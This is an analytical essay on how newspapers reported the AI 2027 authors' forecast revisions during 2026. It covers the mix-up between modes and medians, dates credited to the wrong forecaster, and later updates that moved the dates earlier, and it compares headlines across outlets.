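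According to the authors' records, the forecasters had already made most of the change before the December announcement, so little of it was new in January, though the announcement was still a good occasion for a story about later forecasts. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030" in November 2025, so by the same convention about two of his 2.45 years were public before the group released the model. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the group corrected errors in its April model and he saw evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools could slow programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. The change from "2035" to January 2035 made his forecast, if anything, half a year earlier.

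Even the forecasters find such comparisons difficult. Lifland told AXRP, in an interview recorded before the group's April update, that he had moved his forecasts back by "one to three years or something like that". This is less than the three and a half years in the correction, partly because he was also comparing his old median for a superhuman coder, 2030, with his new one for an Automated Coder, 2032, which he pointed out is a less demanding milestone. His January median for a superhuman coder was 2033, so his forecast for that milestone had moved back by about three years.

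Lifland also described the change without using medians. By his recollection, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That was roughly half the chance of about 40% Kokotajlo had given when the scenario came out. The 20% figure may be the most useful one for readers who wanted to know what had become of "AI 2027", because it is directly about 2027 and they can understand it without an explanation of modes.

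### The most likely year in January 2026

The December announcement did not prominently state a new mode, or most likely year, for AGI, so the newspapers had none to compare with the old one. The correction gives Kokotajlo's most likely year as 2029, two years later than his April 2025 estimate, and Lifland's as 2028.

Lifland's most likely year was thus a year earlier than Kokotajlo's, although his median was four years later. These figures are consistent. Half of Lifland's probability fell before January 2035, which averages less than 6% a year over the nine years from 2026 to 2034, so 2028 could be his most likely year without being very likely. A small change in the probability he gave any one year could move his most likely year a long way while barely changing his median.

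This counts against the defence of 2027 as the scenario's year, or at least limits it. The mode accurately described the authors' beliefs, but it gave little information about when they expected AGI. In a discussion some weeks after the correction, one of the scenario's authors wrote that building a story around the most likely year was fine if the year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the forecasters were open about what they had done. Kokotajlo's 2027 meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet, given what the authors had by then admitted about their medians. The same author also allowed that arguing for a date between Kokotajlo's view and Lifland's would probably have been reasonable.

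### What the authors conceded

The authors were blunt about the newspapers' mistakes and fairly candid about their own part in one of them. They wrote that comparing an old mode with a new median was wrong, "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very ...". The old medians were public, and an Astral Codex Ten post published the day the scenario came out had 2028 in its subtitle. But a reporter on deadline in January would have started with the scenario and the December announcement, and would have needed some luck to find a nine-month-old blog post by one of the co-authors.

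The authors were less willing to share the blame for the impression that they had been sure about 2027. They wrote that they had done their best to make their uncertainty clear, and cited the caveats in the scenario and the paragraph they had recently added to its foreword. "Done our best" is too strong, since they added that paragraph more than seven months after publication. Lifland was more forthcoming on AXRP, where he said the name AI 2027 had contributed to people's focus on dates more than the group had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the authors' median. He still thought the attention had been good overall, because many people had come to take seriously that AGI could arrive soon.

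The authors also mention in the correction that one variant of the April 2025 model had a 2027 median for the superhuman coder. A newspaper could accurately have reported that one of the group's models had once forecast the automation of coding in 2027 and that the new model forecast it several years later. That would have compared two models without claiming anything about what anyone believed. The newspapers instead linked 2027 to superintelligence or the end of humanity, which that median did not describe.

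The authors conceded less in words about the mix-up between Lifland and Kokotajlo than about any other point, but it led to their biggest practical change. They pointed to the label on the original website. Lifland told AXRP that the group had displayed the dates from his inputs because he was the model's first author. But Kokotajlo is much better known, and journalists assumed the dates were his. After the articles appeared, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

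Reporters should have read the label, and the authors were right to complain that they hadn't. Some of the four outlets that made this mistake had probably copied the Guardian, so fewer than four reporters may have overlooked the label themselves. The change was still sensible. It removes the four-year step in the table above, at least for future visitors, and someone who ignores the label will now usually attribute the dates to the right person.

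### Whether "pushed back" was true

The correction does not dispute that the forecasts had moved later. When the authors published AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away, and nine months later it was nearly five years away. AI Futures Project had opened its December announcement by saying that its new model gave later dates for the full automation of coding. A headline saying that AI 2027's lead author had moved his estimate for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030 would have been accurate and still newsworthy.

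The correction does, however, put the delay in a longer history with a graph of both men's medians, which goes back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in the summer of 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. A delay of two or three years is small compared with these changes, and it only returned the medians to roughly where they had been in late 2020 for Kokotajlo and mid-2024 for Lifland.

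The early figures are somewhat uncertain. Kokotajlo had entered a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Lifland inferred the 2070 figure from that and put a question mark after it. The November 2020 figure was for the "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI. But it is clear enough that over several years both men came to expect AGI decades sooner. In 2025 they moved their forecasts later by a small part of that shift, and the newspapers reported only this last change.

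One reader of the correction argued that it would be more interesting to learn which facts or ways of thinking separated the authors from their past selves than to see how the final dates had changed. Lifland replied "fair enough" and pointed to the reasons in the post's notes and in the December announcement. The criticism is a good one, because most of the newspapers' readers would have drawn different conclusions from a delay caused by slow progress in AI than from one caused by the repair of a faulty model, and the correction includes little about the difference.

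### The newspapers' response

A reader who had helped with a similar case asked the authors whether they had contacted the newspapers, and offered to introduce them to people with experience of such disputes. One of the authors replied that they had written to each publication's general contact address, and that only one had answered, denying that anything was wrong with its article. The author did not name that publication. Another reader advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

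None of the five outlets appears to have amended its article. That may be due as much to the complaint as to the outlets. An editor can easily defend an article against the charge that it "implied" confidence, or that it compared two statistics most readers have never heard of. But attributing one man's numbers to another is a factual error, and the label on the website proved it. A short letter about that error alone, sent to the right person at each newspaper, might have had a better chance of getting a correction.

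### Readers of the correction

Some readers thanked the authors for the clarification, but others were still confused. One asked how the authors could expect a superhuman coder to arrive later than AGI, when AGI has to do everything a coder does and more. The authors replied that they didn't, and asked where the reader had seen this. The reader quoted the summary table near the top of the correction, where AI Futures Project gave 2029 and 2028 as the most likely years for AGI, and 2030 and 2033 as the medians for a superhuman coder. The authors explained that the AGI years were modes and the superhuman coder years were medians.

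So a table meant to stop people from comparing modes with medians had led an attentive reader to do just that. Another commenter asked whether it was any wonder that the mass media got the predictions wrong, and thought an organisation so focused on communicating its beliefs was not doing it very well. That is harsh, but the layout made a misreading likely. The AGI medians were in the third row of the same table, and putting them first would have prevented the misunderstanding.

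A different commenter recommended "words of estimative probability". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, used that phrase in 1964 when he proposed that intelligence reports give words such as "probable" a fixed numerical meaning. On Kent's scale, "probably not" covers chances of about 20% to 40%, and "chances about even" covers 40% to 60%. Kokotajlo's 40% for AGI by the end of 2027 falls on the border. If either phrase had appeared next to the scenario's title, journalists would have found it much harder to report that the authors were confident about 2027. But fixed words would not have addressed the other two complaints, because a word for a probability doesn't show whose forecast it is. They would also have hidden much of the later change, since a forecast can fall from 40% to 20% and still count as "probably not".

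The same problem came up in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026). Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to narrow the arrival of transformative AI down to a few years, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A reader who liked the essay asked what to tell friends who want to know when the AI apocalypse is coming, since a single year would be dishonest and "between 2030 and 2040" had struck people as hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

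Another participant proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores. Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder is a rough example. From memory, he told AXRP that his 20th percentile was about the end of 2027 and his 75th was in the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. His median was about 2032. A newspaper could print those numbers in one sentence, and readers probably wouldn't mistake them for a schedule. Ord's questioner doubted the proposal would work, and guessed that three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of the people they knew.

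Ord's own method may be the most promising for a general audience. He divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. These figures show, without statistical terms, that the forecast is spread out and that an early arrival is a real possibility.

The questioner had also wondered why the scenario was not called "AI 2031", since its author's 50% point was at about 2031. This repeated the Washington Post's mistake of comparing a January 2026 median with a title from April 2025. Ord replied with a link to an explanation of how the authors' views had changed. The questioner then made a better objection, using the correct medians for April 2025 (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland), and still found it "a bit disingenuous" to build a scenario around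 the most likely year.

### Does the exact date matter?

Five days before the correction, Steven Novella (2026), in *The AI 2027 Scenario*, dismissed the argument over dates as "a small criticism". Novella, a neurologist who writes a blog about science and scepticism, thought the scenario unlikely as a whole but each of its basic elements plausible. He suggested adding twenty years to the dates and asking whether that makes you feel much better. He placed the end of humanity in the mid-2030s, about five years later than the scenario does, but this does not weaken his argument.

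This is a persuasive reply to people who took the delay as proof that AI 2027 was nonsense. If unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, it would do so whether it arrived in 2030 or 2047. A later forecast therefore does not refute the argument that such an AI would be dangerous.

But Novella added that the amount of time does matter, because people need it to anticipate problems and think about fixes. Twenty more years would be enough to train a generation of researchers and negotiate treaties. Even a few years can change which projects are worth starting. Ord gives the example of writing a book. On his own forecast, it has about a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to be useful, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same book might not be worth starting for someone who expected AGI in 2028. Anyone making such a decision in January 2026 had good reason to care whether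 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by two and a half years or by seven.

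## Coverage after the authors moved their forecasts earlier, April to November 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to move his forecast earlier within one to three months, and on 2 April 2026 he did. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in August and November. If newspapers covered the January revision because this group's forecasts mattered, they had at least as much reason to cover these changes, since earlier dates leave people less time to prepare.

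### April and August

The AI Futures Project gave its April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo to roughly mid-2029 and Lifland to roughly mid-2033.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier mainly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. METR had revised its measurements, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

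Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement saves about six months. Roughly a third of the change in his median in April therefore came from a new guess about the capability required rather than from measured AI progress.

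Even so, Kokotajlo changed his forecast more in April than he had before the January headlines. His AGI median had moved about half a year later, from "around 2030" in November to December 2030 in the January forecast. In April it moved earlier by about three times as much.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also begun to check the scenario against events, and found that quantitative measures of AI were advancing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that speed, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32. The progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July.

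By August they put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures they counted. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts as "slightly shorter". Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was now January 2030, and Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, chose January 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier, to November 2027. That is a larger change than "slightly" suggests, and it put his median in the year when coding is automated in AI 2027.

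The August update's main novelty was a way to forecast the Automated Coder without guessing what time horizon it needs. The authors estimated "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumed that the part above 1 keeps doubling. Kokotajlo thought uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

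log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. He got an earlier date from the full model, in which the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it varied widely. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate it, reported about 4. Putting 1.2 into the formula gives May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

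Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him similar dates. But AI Futures Project admitted that the authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

From August on, the authors' dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. They had not been clear about this before. Reporters who leave out that condition present a forecast of what AI companies could do as a prediction of what will happen.

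### "2027 After All"

On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, outside the group's usual schedule, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They focused on the superhuman AI researcher, which they defined roughly as AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

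Their biggest single reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. That implies that AI's help alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

When the forecasters used their model to reproduce AI 2027, progress reached that pace in about April 2027, five months later than METR's figures implied for the real world. In their August forecasts, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

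The authors also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo had put this chance at about 40% when AI 2027 came out and about 20% in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the new figures assume no slowdown and the earlier ones may not. Still, the group's forecasts for 2027 were now close to or higher than those that Kokotajlo, its most confident member, had held in April 2025.

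That makes "After All" a fair description of how Kokotajlo's forecast changed, but an awkward choice for a group that had complained in January about being portrayed as confident in 2027. The phrase suggests that the authors had jointly forecast 2027 and then given it up, but Lifland had never expected AGI that early. The subtitle also omits the condition about a slowdown, and a reader could easily miss that some of the authors still thought AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

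The forecast itself warranted caution. The authors warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors. Their methods gave dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. METR's 80% figure was a guess, and Anthropic had removed much of the supporting evidence from the public report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thought many of these revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. This criticism also applies to the AI Futures Project, although it had been moving its dates earlier since April.

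### How the press covered the earlier dates

News searches for the three updates found no reports from the Guardian, the Independent, UNILAD Tech, Inc., the Daily Mirror or the Washington Post. The searches did not cover each outlet's archive or include a separate search for the April update, so they could have missed an article. Still, several stories about the January revision had appeared within days and were easy to find.

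The fullest report found on the November update was *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), published in Chinese by the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) on 12 November. Its headline translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may come next year". Near the top, the article gives the condition about a slowdown. It explains what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do, lists three methods whose dates are more than a year apart, and points out that METR's 80% was a guess. It also has a section on the evidence that Anthropic removed.

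凤凰网's article is much better than the January coverage and does not mention extinction. Kokotajlo had written on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, which would have made an easy doomsday headline. The article quotes him near the start, then goes on to METR's numbers.

The article contains one mistake, in the attached summary, which says the forecast for the super AI researcher moved five months earlier. Five months was the gap between real progress and the scenario, as the article itself explains. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by more than that, from even odds by the end of 2028 to better than even by the end of 2027. Newspapers had made the same kind of mistake in January, measuring from the scenario when they meant to measure from a forecast.

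A week later, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in Defense One, an American publication about the military, that experts thought superintelligence could come as early as 2027. Its sister site Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in government, also carried the article. The reason given in the summary is that AI is making research faster, which could start a runaway loop. The headline is suitably tentative in using "may", and it is about the arrival of an AI, not the end of humanity.

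General news outlets still wrote about human extinction, but under headlines unrelated to the new dates. *AI povede k vyhynutí lidstva, varoval odborník* ("AI will lead to the extinction of humanity, an expert warned"), published by the Czech news site Novinky.cz in about July 2026, reports a warning from Kokotajlo. The summary describes AI 2027 as a forecast that AI and a struggle between great powers will "soon" wipe out humanity, which presents one of its two endings as a prediction. It then describes his newest work, probably *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a more optimistic vision. A reader could think he had become less worried, although he had moved his dates earlier only a few months before.

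In September, less than a month after Kokotajlo's median for automated coding reached 2027, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reported another of his warnings. Neither the headline nor the summary gives a date for the predicted outcome. In the summary, a former OpenAI researcher warns that AI "could" turn people into a protected curiosity, while the headline omits "former" and replaces "could" with "will".

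| Published in 2026 | Outlet | Event in the headline | Timing in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | The Guardian | Possible destruction of humanity | Later than before |
| About July | Novinky.cz | Human extinction | None |
| 10 September | IBTimes UK | People kept in "zoos" | None |
| 12 November | 凤凰网 | Superhuman AI researcher | Perhaps next year |
| 19 November | Defense One | Superintelligence | As soon as next year |

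Five headlines are too few to establish a general rule, and a single newspaper's choices could explain some of the pattern. The summary of Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) is a partial exception, because it combines extinction with a date. It says people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", but it doesn't attribute this to a revised forecast.

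The November headlines do resemble January's in that all of them are about experts changing their minds. The Guardian's expert "delays", eWeek's "rethinks", Phoenix's "changes his tune", and someone in Defense One's headline confesses to a serious mistake. Reversals seem to be newsworthy in either direction. In January, though, reporters could combine the reversal with the story of a prophet whose doomsday had failed to arrive, which they could not do once the dates moved earlier.

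The November update also had more competition, because reporters could find alarming dates elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, many people were revising their forecasts in response to METR's report, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

Mowshowitz also listed several things that people mean by "timelines", from the time until somebody develops an AI with particular abilities to the time until everyone is physically dead. The November reports discussed only the abilities, whereas most of the January headlines had led with the deaths.

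Specialist media gave the earlier dates more coverage. In November 2025 Krishnan had wanted Dwarkesh Patel to invite Kokotajlo back to explain why his forecast had moved later. Kokotajlo appeared on the podcast a year later, but by then his forecast was moving earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while his opponent, Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%. Patel added that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year". That may be true of his median, but it presents a probability as a plain expectation, as the title AI 2027 had done.

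### The 2034 claim in October

In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on the website Auton AI News on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years were wrong. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and 2034 was the website's date for superintelligence, not AGI.

The claim was also nine months old. By October Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier twice, and his median for the Automated Coder was just over a year away. The headline used the present tense, "Pushes", which made an old and mistaken report look like that week's news.

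Voss probably took the claim from the January coverage, directly or through another article. Like eWeek's report, Voss's article includes the "somewhat slower" quotation and gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding and around 2034 for superintelligence. But it gives different reasons for the change. According to the article, Kokotajlo had cited practical limits on scaling up AI, and it adds energy supplies and data centre construction as constraints. The forecasters had attributed most of the change to corrections in their own model.

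The error mattered because Voss used the supposed delay to begin an argument that AGI is far away. Voss supported that argument with a 2024 remark from the AI researcher François Chollet, a March 2025 survey and a December 2025 prediction that progress would stall. By writing "He isn't alone in that reassessment," Voss presented Kokotajlo as supporting a view he did not hold, four weeks before Kokotajlo and his colleagues published "2027 After All".

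Searches found no established outlet repeating the 2034 claim this late in the year, so the Auton AI News article may be an isolated case. But the January articles were apparently still uncorrected in October, so a writer who found them then would have had no warning that the claim was wrong.

Even after the authors published *AI 2040: Plan A* in the summer of 2026, the foreword to AI 2027 by Kokotajlo and colleagues still had a link to "our latest forecasts" that led to those of 26 January. Readers who followed it would have found the correct medians for January, but not the earlier dates that had replaced them.
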